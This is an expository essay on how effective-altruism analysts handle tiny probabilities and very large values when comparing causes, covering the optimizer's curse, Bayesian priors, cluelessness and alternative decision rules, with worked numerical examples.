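A flaw rate of one in 1,000 is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals get, and many errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff make dosing errors about 1% to 2% of the time. A model can also be too narrow. The model for the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Sometimes the underlying theory is wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth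 was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.

The other unknown, P(X | not A), is much harder to estimate. If it is 10% in the example, the risk rises to one in 10,000, but if it is one in a million, the risk only doubles to two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to use for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had studied the collider's safety spoke of a risk below 10^-40. If the safety argument had even a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw had a one in a million chance of leading to disaster, the risk would be 10^-10.

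A flaw in a safety analysis doesn't necessarily mean there is danger, though. An analysis for an earlier accelerator used about 30 steps to put the risk below 2 × 10^-9 per year. Tegmark and Bostrom later noticed that it ignored a selection effect, since nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. After correcting for this, they lowered the upper limit to 10^-12 per year.

Extra uncertainty can lower a probability as well as raise it, as Ord and colleagues agree, but it is likely to raise an estimate of one in a billion because almost any value of P(X | not A) is higher than that. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is mistaken and the report's figure should stand, the estimate is about 10^-7, or 100 times the report's.

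In debates about AI futures, the formula often helps people who expect the future to be large. At a constant extinction risk of 20% per century, settlers have about a 10^-1260 chance of surviving long enough to cross the galaxy. But if there is a 1% chance that the risk is not constant, and a 1% chance that they survive that long in that case, the probability is at least one in 10,000. Doubt about a very large value has much less effect. If a model gives a future a value of 10^30 and there is a 99.9% chance that the model is worthless, the expected value is still 10^27.

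### Why the winning option disappoints

When someone chooses the option with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high, even if every estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so anyone who believes it should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

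The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. If they are one standard deviation apart, the disappointment averages 0.54, and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, it averages 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) acknowledged in a correction.

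Errors in estimates of the future are more likely to multiply than to add. If three futures are equally valuable and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude, the highest estimate will on average be 1.7 orders too high, a factor of 50. With 30 such futures, it will on average be about 4 orders too high, a factor of 12,000. So the more futures an analyst compares, the more they will overestimate the value of the one that ranks highest.

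Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes people expect too much from the option they choose, but doesn't mean they chose badly. This is true when every estimate is equally reliable, but when some are much less reliable than others, the ranking can be wrong too. Suppose a well-studied charity is worth exactly 100, and ten speculative projects are each worth 1 but have estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. At least one of the projects will look better than the charity 82% of the time.

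Smith and Winkler propose choosing a prior for the true values, specifying how accurate the estimates are, and combining the two using Bayes' rule. The analyst then ranks the options by the corrected averages. If the prior and the stated accuracy are right, the expected disappointment is zero, however many options there are. In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Luke Muehlhauser considered this solution straightforward.

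### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar proposal in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011). One of his examples is BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by their reviews. The site in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site-wide average of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three perfect reviews then scored 3.97, while one with a hundred scored 4.88.

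The site gave no reason for choosing ten, and the choice can decide the ranking. Suppose one beer has ten perfect reviews and another has 1,000 reviews averaging 4.5. With ten extra reviews each, the second beer ranks higher, but with only one extra review each, the first does.

For charities, Karnofsky measures the reliability of an estimate by the size of its likely error instead of by the number of reviews. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, derived the formula for GiveWell. If the prior is centred on μ with a standard deviation of σ_P, and the estimate is m with an error of σ_E, then

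corrected centre = (μ/σ_P² + m/σ_E²) / (1/σ_P² + 1/σ_E²)

In Amodei's example, men's heights average 69 inches with a standard deviation of 3, and somebody measures two men with an instrument whose error is 30 inches. The readings are 100 and 20 inches, but the corrected heights are 69.3 and 68.5. When a measurement is that poor, even a fivefold difference between two readings is very weak evidence of a real difference.

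Karnofsky then considers Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger demands money and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. If the prior for an action's value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and somebody claims a value of X with an error that is also X, the corrected value is X/(X² + 1). This is 0.099 for a claim of 10 and 0.001 for a claim of 1,000, so the larger claim has the smaller corrected value. But this result depends on the error growing as fast as the claim. If the error stayed at 10, the corrected value for a claim of 1,000 would be 9.9.

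Karnofsky objects to the common practice of multiplying an estimate by a fixed discount, such as a 0.01% chance that it is right, because a large enough claim can overcome any such discount. In the comments, he told Ord that *Probing the Improbable* makes this mistake when it allows for a 90% chance that its own method is wrong. Ord replied that the paper is consistent with Bayesian reasoning but doesn't assume a bell-shaped prior, even on a log scale, so they disagree about the prior's shape.

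### The same correction on a log scale

Dickens's spreadsheet uses a lognormal prior, so the correction applies to the logarithm of the estimate. Suppose a model gives a project a value of 10^30, with an error of 10 orders of magnitude, and the prior is centred on 1, with a spread of 3 orders of magnitude. The base-10 logarithm is 30 for the estimate and 0 for the prior's centre. The estimate gets a weight of 9/(9 + 100), or 8.3%, so the corrected logarithm is about 2.5 and the median is about 300.

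| Prior spread, in orders | Mean before seeing the estimate | Corrected median | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 14 | 2 | 27 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 14 | 380,000 |
| 3 | 2 × 10^10 | 300 | 10^12 |

Moving from the narrowest prior to the widest raises the corrected mean by more than 11 orders of magnitude. Most of that increase comes from the prior alone, because the mean of a lognormal distribution rises steeply with its width. With a spread of 3 orders of magnitude, the prior's mean is already 2 × 10^10, and updating on the estimate of 10^30 multiplies it by only about 40.

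The correction therefore itself depends on an arbitrary parameter. Dickens chose a spread of 0.5 orders of magnitude because it gave sensible results for familiar charities. In an early comparison described in *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection*, AI safety scored higher than animal advocacy only when the spread was at least 3 orders of magnitude, which Dickens considered far too wide.

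The assumed spread in cost-effectiveness matters even among ordinary health charities. David Barry, a commenter on Karnofsky's essay, started from a published estimate of $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease and assumed it described a charity in the top 5%. If the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude in cost per life saved, the typical charity spends about $4,500 to save a life, but if they span only one, it spends about $260. Barry thought this might explain why GiveWell and another group, Giving What We Can, recommended different charities.

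The corrected mean also depends on what "unbiased" means. Karnofsky calls an estimate unbiased if it is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the table uses that definition. In the note, Amodei also says that the error has a mean of one, but a lognormal error can't have both properties. If the error does have a mean of one, the corrected mean in the last row rises from 10^12 to about 3 × 10^21.

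### Priors with heavier tails

A Pareto prior has a heavier tail than a lognormal one. Under a Pareto prior, the chance that a project's value exceeds x is proportional to x^-α, so it falls by the same factor each time x doubles. Under a lognormal prior, that factor grows with each doubling.

A lognormal prior removes a fixed share of an estimate's orders of magnitude. If the estimate is large enough, a Pareto prior instead removes a fixed number of them, proportional to the square of the error. The table gives corrected means for an estimate of 10^30 under three priors, each with a median of 1.

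| Prior | Estimate's error is 2 orders | Estimate's error is 10 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, spread of 0.5 orders | 110 | 2.3 |
| Lognormal, spread of 3 orders | 9 × 10^23 | 10^12 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 6 × 10^20 | 2.3 |

With an error of 2 orders of magnitude, the Pareto prior lowers the estimate by about 9 orders. If the estimate rises from 10^30 to 10^40, the corrected mean also rises by 10 orders, whereas under the narrow lognormal prior it rises only from 110 to 420. Dickens, who considered a Pareto prior the second most plausible choice, observed that it makes projects with high but unreliable estimates look much better. But a heavy tail preserves a huge estimate only if the error is fairly small. With an error of 10 orders, the Pareto prior discards almost the whole estimate, just as the narrow lognormal prior does.

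### What a narrow prior rules out

Carl Shulman objected to Karnofsky's essay that a thin-tailed prior amounts to a very strong claim about the world. If the prior is a normal distribution, as in Karnofsky's worked examples, a charity has only a one in hundreds of billions chance of being seven standard deviations above the median. Someone with that prior could never accept that smallpox vaccination did hundreds of times more good than typical charity, because a hoax or a mistake in the data would always be more likely. A lognormal prior allows for differences of that size, but it has the same problem with astronomically large ones.

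Shulman argues that a narrow prior on the value of charitable projects implies that humanity almost certainly has no vast future, and calls this the "Charity Doomsday Argument". For a few million dollars a year, astronomers have found about 90% of the asteroids large enough to cause another mass extinction. If humanity has a vast future, some work of this kind must have been enormously valuable, which a narrow prior makes nearly impossible. Under a lognormal prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, the chance that a project is worth 10^30 times the median is about 10^-784. With this prior, even somebody who watched spacecraft settle the galaxy would have to conclude that it was a trick. Shulman finds it absurd that we could learn from intuitions about charities that humanity is almost certainly doomed.

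Karnofsky rejected the conclusion too, and explained that the prior described how charities compare once all their indirect effects are included. If a vast future multiplies the value of nearly everything people do today, charities can all matter enormously and still differ only modestly from each other. This is a good reply, but it limits when the correction can be used. The narrow prior doesn't apply when an analyst compares one project's effects on the far future with only the immediate effects of another, as Dickens mostly does in his scores.

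A probability of 10^-784 is also the kind of number that *Probing the Improbable* warns about, since the prior may be wrong. Suppose someone is 99.9% confident in the spread of 0.5 orders but gives a 0.1% chance to a spread of 3. The corrected mean for the 10^30 estimate then rises from 2.3 to about 1.3 billion, and almost all of it comes from the wider prior. A narrow prior therefore gives little protection to anyone who maximises expected value and has slight doubts about that prior.

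### Is there a practical correction?

Christian Smith, a former GiveWell analyst, accepts that the optimizer's curse is real but argues that effective altruists usually can't correct for it. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), Smith says the Bayesian solution may work well for an organisation with plenty of records of what it predicted and what it achieved. Most charitable projects have no such records, and for new causes nobody has had a chance to collect them. Without them, the Bayesian solution requires finding the right prior, which is even harder than the original problem.

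Karnofsky agrees that a formal prior is usually impossible to justify, and prefers to rely on intuition and open discussion. Smith finds this odd, because anyone who really had a prior in mind could draw it and do the calculation, even if the prior was poorly justified. Smith thinks that Karnofsky is describing ordinary critical thinking, and that calling it Bayesian makes it sound like an established mathematical method. Smith offers no alternative formula.

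The objection is strong against anyone who presents a corrected figure as reliable. It is less persuasive as a reason to leave an estimate uncorrected, because leaving it uncorrected amounts to using an infinitely wide prior. In the worked example, such a prior would leave the median at 10^30 and put the mean at about 10^145. Smith doesn't recommend taking estimates literally either, and suggests looking for projects that seem good under several models.

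### The leverage penalty

Other corrections apply only to claims that a few people can affect an astronomical number of others. In response to Pascal's Mugging, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that whether huge numbers of people get hurt should have little to do with what any one person says they can bring about (reported in Tomasik 2016, *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented Pascal's Mugging, calls this a leverage penalty.

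The reasoning is that if a huge number of people exist, very few of them can control what happens to all the rest. Suppose 10^30 people will ever live and the 10^10 alive at one particular time determine what happens to everyone. Each of those 10^10 is responsible for 10^20 lives on average, but a randomly chosen person has a 10^-20 chance of being one of them, so the expected number of lives that person is responsible for is 1. It is still 1 if the future is a million times larger, because the chance is then a million times smaller.

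Yudkowsky objects that the penalty can require us to ignore any amount of evidence. If a being with apparently unlimited power tore open the sky to prove that it could save an unimaginable number of people, the penalty could still make its offer too improbable to believe. Shulman objects to narrow priors on similar grounds. We also have evidence that we are in an unusual position, since we appear to live on the planet where our civilisation began, before it has settled any others. Tomasik replies that a universe with enough computing power to make such an offer could also contain vast numbers of fake offers, so the penalty seems roughly right.

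The penalty also depends on how one reasons about one's own existence. The Self-Indication Assumption cancels it, just as it cancels the Doomsday Argument.

### Tomasik's argument from simulations

Tomasik reaches a similar result without imposing a penalty. Advanced civilisations might run many simulations of planets like ours, most of them probably short because long ones need far more computing power. If so, most beings who make exactly the choices you make could be living in simulations with no distant future. They could still help others now, but any effort to shape the distant future would achieve nothing.

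Let N be the amount of conscious experience in the long-term future of an average civilisation and E the amount on Earth over the next century or two. F is the fraction of N that consists of simulated planets whose inhabitants are about to settle space. Each real planet then has about F × N/E simulated counterparts. T is how much more a unit of future experience matters, because it may be more intense or easier to influence, and D is a discount for how hard it is to affect the far future. The value of working on the far future (L) relative to helping in the short term (S) is

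L/S = T × D / (E/N + F)

Tomasik assumes that E/N is perhaps 10^-30 or less. He guesses 10^4 for T and 10^-3 for D. If nobody runs such simulations, F is zero and the far future is 10^31 times as important. If F is 10^-6, the ratio falls to 10^7. A larger future no longer raises the ratio, because a civilisation with twice the resources would also run twice as many simulations.

Tomasik concludes that the far future probably still matters more, though by much less than many longtermists assume. He thinks F could be close to 1 or below 10^-15, which puts the ratio anywhere from about 10 to more than 10^16. If F is close to 1 and T is 1, meaning that future experience is no more intense than ours, helping now is about 1,000 times better.

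The main objection is that we may not be in a simulation, and that even a small chance of living on the real Earth should make the far future dominate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that F is zero and a 99% chance that it is 10^-6. Counting only the effects of one's own actions gives a ratio of about 10^29, nearly all of it from the 1% case. Tomasik instead counts the effects of every copy that makes the same choice. In the 99% case there are about 10^24 simulated copies for each real one, so short-term help also has astronomical effects, and the ratio stays near 10^7.

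The two methods agree when F is known but differ here by 22 orders of magnitude. Tomasik's answer also assumes that helping many near-identical people in different simulations is worth proportionally more than helping one. Tomasik finds this intuitive, but someone who thinks duplicate lives add little value would again give the far future much more weight.

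## How can one choose when the inputs cannot be pinned down?

Priors and penalties adjust an expected value, so they can be used only if one exists. Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the future may not have an expected value.

### When an expected value does not exist

Suppose somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, the outcome has a value of 2^n/n if n is odd and −2^n/n if n is even. The possible values are 2, −2, 8/3, −4, ..., with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, .... Multiplying each value by its probability gives 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, ....

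Added in that order, the terms approach 0.69. But taking two gains for every loss gives 1.04, taking two losses for every gain gives 0.35, and the terms can be ordered to give any total. An expected value shouldn't depend on the order of the outcomes, so this gamble, which decision theorists call the Pasadena game, has no expected value. If there is any chance above zero that somebody will play it for moral stakes, the whole future has no expected value either. Expected value theory then cannot be used to compare any two options, or even to show that an option is as good as itself.

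Wilkinson accepts that we might know nobody will ever play this game, and so offers a more realistic case. Life spreads to clusters, such as groups of galaxies, which the expansion of the universe eventually carries too far apart to affect one another. Each cluster may die out or found another. If the two are equally likely, life eventually dies out everywhere, but in rare cases it first spreads so widely that the expected number of clusters stays at one forever. Over unlimited time, the expected number of cluster-years is therefore infinite, although the actual number will be finite. If life in the clusters may turn out either good or bad on average, the good futures add plus infinity to the expected value and the bad ones add minus infinity, so the total is undefined. It remains undefined even if good futures are more likely than bad ones, because both infinities remain.

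Wilkinson argues that we don't know for certain that physics limits how large the future can be, and that any probability above zero for the model is enough to cause the problem. A firm ceiling would restore the expected value, but its size would depend on the ceiling. When clusters are equally likely to die out or reproduce, the expected number of cluster-years grows roughly with the square root of the ceiling, so a ceiling 10^20 times higher makes the expected future about 10^10 times larger.

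Wilkinson extends expected value theory. He orders the possible outcomes from worst to best, ignores the most extreme 1% at each end, and calculates the contribution of the rest. He then repeats this ignoring only 0.1% at each end, then 0.01%, and so on, and takes the value the results approach. For a gamble that is symmetric around zero, that value is zero. To compare two options, he pairs their outcomes by rank and does the same with the differences.

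This rule breaks Independence, the principle that if A is better than B, a coin toss between A and C is better than a coin toss between B and C. Trimming both ends equally may also look arbitrary. Trimming the good end half as much as the bad end would change the value of the symmetric cluster model from zero to infinity. Wilkinson replies that only equal trimming gives every symmetric gamble the value at its centre.

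Under the extended theory, if the cluster model leans towards good futures, any increase in the chance of reaching them, however small, is better than saving any finite number of lives today. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory has this implication. The extension therefore makes options comparable again, but it gives even more weight to remote possibilities than the ordinary theory does.

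### Two policies and three populations

An invented example with finite numbers makes the other proposals easier to compare. A health programme saves 1,000 lives today. A safety programme that costs the same lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a trillion. The table shows how many lives each programme saves in expectation.

| Future lives if humanity survives | Health | Safety |
|---|---|---|
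| 10^11 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 10^14 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 10^12 |

### Best guesses

The standard advice is to give each population a probability and choose the policy with the higher expected value. With probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%, Safety saves about 10^10 lives in expectation, far more than Health. Health does better only if the probability of the largest population is below about one in a billion.

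*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) defends precise guesses by citing the record of political forecasters. In December 2017, after almost no research, Lewis gave a 10% chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019, and none did. On a range of such questions, Lewis's average error score was about 0.23 and the median forecaster's was about 0.32. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.5. Somebody who refused to name a probability would have passed up many good bets.

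This is decent evidence that quick guesses can contain information, but the questions were about the next year or so. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) cites Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of expert political predictions declined towards chance about five years ahead. Lewis concedes that no question about the very long run has ever been settled, but thinks such questions differ from short-run ones only in degree.

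Lewis also thinks people should spend far more effort on the guesses that matter most. If a thousand years of thought would leave your estimate unchanged, you should act on it. If a few more days of thought could change the estimate, and the ranking depends on it, they are probably worth the time.

A precise guess can also favour Health. *Axiological Cluelessness* considers someone so ignorant of the distant future that good and bad outcomes seem equally likely. The expected value of the future is then zero, so preventing extinction is worth only the lives of people alive at the time. But in the example, Safety again has the higher expected value if the chance that the future is good rises from 50% to just over 50.000005%, a difference too small for anyone to judge.

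### Acting only when all the probabilities agree

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about long-term effects. She calls one of them simple cluelessness. For example, helping an old lady across the road changes who meets whom, and therefore which children are born, so it might lead to a future dictator. But not helping her is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out in expectation.

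In complex cluelessness, we have real reasons on both sides of a choice and no clear way to weigh them. Bednets that save children's lives may increase the population, or reduce it because parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population might produce more inventions or do more environmental damage. These arguments are too different to cancel out neatly.

Greaves explores the idea that a rational person in this position would have a set of probability functions instead of one. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, combines such sets with the maximality rule, by which we should prefer one act to another only if it has the higher expected value under every function in the set. By this rule, donors who want to do the most good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation, which saves a child's life for about $4,500, to Make-A-Wish, which spends about $7,500 on a treat for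 a seriously ill child. Even a tiny effect on extinction risk would outweigh the life saved, and nobody knows which donation has the better effect. Mogensen doesn't insist on the rule and is inclined to think the usual rankings of charities are right. But he knows of no decision theory that supports those rankings without understating our uncertainty.

In the example, the maximality rule selects Safety if every function assigns the largest population a probability of at least one in a million. If even one function assigns it a probability below one in a billion, the rule selects neither policy. The rule may select neither even for someone who is certain of the largest population, because the health programme could have long-term effects too. If that programme might raise or lower extinction risk by two in a trillion, either policy could be better.

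*Resource guide* (DiGiovanni, 2025) summarises a series of essays that extends the argument to consequences nobody has thought of. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) argues that to prefer an action on impartial grounds, we need some reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would prefer it too. DiGiovanni thinks our understanding of those consequences is too coarse to give us such a reason, so we have no impartial grounds for preferring any action to any other. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us, he adds.

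Greaves questions arguments of this kind because choosing a job or deciding whether to have children also involves reasons that are hard to weigh, yet few people conclude they have no idea what to do. DiGiovanni replies that we understand everyday situations much better, and that people trying to improve the whole future have often discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions. For example, early warnings about advanced AI may have encouraged people to found companies that build it. This reply makes it reasonable to treat the far future differently from everyday choices, but it doesn't determine how wide the set of probabilities should be.

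The maximality rule also gives the most extreme member of the set a veto. *a note against the maximality rule* imagines someone whose probability that pausing AI development would reduce existential risk ranges from 0.45 to 0.65. Most of that range favours a pause, but the rule permits supporting it, opposing it or doing nothing. Lewis adds that new evidence may never narrow the set. If the set starts with every possible bias for a coin, some function in it will still assign tails a higher probability than heads, however many times the coin lands heads.

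The rule can even let someone turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose one bet pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet pays $15 if it doesn't rain and loses $10 if it does. Taking both earns $5 whether or not it rains. But if someone's probabilities for rain range from 10% to 90%, each bet has a negative expected value under some of them, so the rule allows them to refuse both, one after the other.

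DiGiovanni defends the set by arguing that any single probability would be arbitrary, since we have no reason to choose it over many others. But the edges of the set are arbitrary too. *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that no sharp line separates plausible from implausible probabilities, and that drawing the line slightly differently can change the verdict. In the example, it matters a great deal whether one in two billion falls inside the set or just outside.

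A different rule for sets of probabilities is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If one of the probability functions assigns probability 1 to the smallest population, this means choosing Health, because 1,000 is more than 0.1. Someone following the rule takes both rain bets, provided they plan ahead. Mogensen objects that such pessimism may be rationally permissible but surely isn't required.

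### Ceilings and thresholds

Adopting one of the bounded views of value discussed earlier can also stop remote possibilities from dominating. Wilkinson shows that gambles like the cluster model have a definite expected utility again if additional value or disvalue counts for less and less as outcomes become very good or very bad. The simplest such view sets a strict ceiling on value.

Suppose the whole future counts for at most a fixed number of lives, while lives saved today count in full. With the earlier probabilities, Health has the higher expected value if the ceiling is below about 10^17 lives, and Safety does if it is higher. However, anyone with a strict ceiling would rather have a future exactly at the ceiling for certain than a 99% chance of one a thousand times larger. People who think every additional happy life matters equally will find that hard to accept.

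One can instead treat any probability below some threshold as zero. With a threshold of one in a billion, the safety programme's effect is ignored and Health has the higher expected value. Hardly anyone considers the chance of a meteorite strike when planning a walk, and it seems strange for a one-in-a-trillion chance to determine how to spend money that could save a thousand people. The rule would also discard the tiny chances of enormous payoffs that Tarsney found the case for longtermism may depend on.

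But a billion programmes like this one would together lower extinction risk by a tenth of a percentage point, and a funder who assessed them separately would reject them all. The answer also depends on how one describes the choice. The safety programme has a one-in-a-trillion chance of making the difference between survival and extinction, which is below the threshold. It can also be described as raising humanity's chance of survival from, say, 80% to very slightly more than 80%, and neither of those probabilities is near the threshold.

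### Using several models

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky proposes limiting the influence of any one argument. Sequence thinking puts a best guess for every factor into a single model and accepts the result. Cluster thinking looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as a cost-effectiveness estimate, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and gives little weight to the uncertain ones. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another gets no more weight than an equally shaky argument that it is 10 times better.

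Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people settle space. A sequence thinker reduces the second charity's estimate by 95% for speculation, 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% for expert opinion and 95% for the track record of such charities. Together, these cuts divide it by 8,000. The sequence thinker divides the vaccine charity's estimate by only 4, but would still choose the space charity if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher. A cluster thinker would choose the vaccines, because the more reliable considerations all favour them.

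Karnofsky argues that one bad input can ruin a long chain of reasoning. Robin Hanson's case for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) has ten steps, each with a probability of 50% to 80%, so their product is between 0.1% and 11%. If one of those probabilities should have been 10^-5, the product would be at most about one in 750,000. Karnofsky adds that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models without letting any one dominate.

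The drawback is that real differences in scale can disappear. Karnofsky acknowledges that cluster thinking may give "Charity A seems like the better organization" as much weight as the claim that Charity B's goal is 200 billion times as important. The result also depends on what counts as a separate perspective. If each population in the example gets one vote, Health wins by two to one. But if we replace the largest population with three scenarios of the same size (biological settlers, digital minds, and both), Safety wins by three to two.

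In robust decision making, a method from policy analysis, one looks for an option that does tolerably well across many models, even if it is not the best in any of them. If "tolerably" means saving at least a hundredth as many lives as the better policy, Health fails for the largest population and Safety fails for the smallest, so neither is robust.

The method encourages analysts to look for new options, and a good one here is to split the budget between the two policies. If half the money buys half the effect, the split saves at least half as many lives as the better policy, whichever population is right. That minimum also depends on neither policy doing harm, as in the table. Someone who trusts the original probabilities will object that the split gives up about five billion expected lives.

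### What each rule recommends

The table gives each rule's answer for two different settings.

| Rule | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 1% chance of the largest population: Safety | Future equally likely to be good or bad: Health |
| Agreement of all probabilities | Largest population always at least one in a million: Safety | Sometimes below one in a billion: silent |
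| Highest worst case | Largest population always at least one in a million: Safety | Smallest population sometimes certain: Health |
| Ceiling on the future's value | 10^15 lives: Health | 10^20 lives: Safety |
| Ignoring small probabilities | Below 10^-9: Health | Below 10^-15: Safety |
| Cluster thinking | One vote for each population: Health | Three votes for the largest: Safety |
| Robust decision making | Two policies only: silent | Splitting allowed: split |

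Each rule's answer can change with the rule's own setting, so adopting a rule replaces an argument about population with an argument about that setting. Some settings are easier to defend than others. Most people would probably accept that the probability of 10^24 future lives is greater than one in a billion, but it is hard to justify a ceiling of 10^15 lives over one of 10^20.

### The case for writing the numbers down

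Judging consequences without an explicit model still involves guesses. DiGiovanni argues that a rule of thumb can justify a choice on impartial grounds only if we have some reason to think it tracks the consequences, and any such reason is at least a rough model of them.

A funder who wants to save as many lives as possible might choose Health by instinct. That choice makes sense only if the funder gives the largest population a probability below one in a billion, thinks the safety programme lowers extinction risk by much less than one in a trillion (below about 10^-19 with the original probabilities), or expects the future to be bad or nearly neutral. Writing the numbers down shows which of these the funder believes. It might also show that two people who seemed to disagree about the size of the future actually disagree about whether the programme works.

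Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for decisions but thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it makes assumptions visible and can lead to surprising conclusions that a cautious weighing of perspectives would suppress. Making assumptions visible also lets others criticize them. Shulman could show that Dickens's figures for hedonium and insects contradicted each other only because Dickens had published both.

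The argument doesn't apply to somebody who funds the health programme out of compassion for people dying now, or to keep a promise, because they aren't making a hidden guess about the population of the galaxy. Publishing a number can also give it more authority than its author intended. One reader of Rethink Priorities' model feared this would happen with its default settings.
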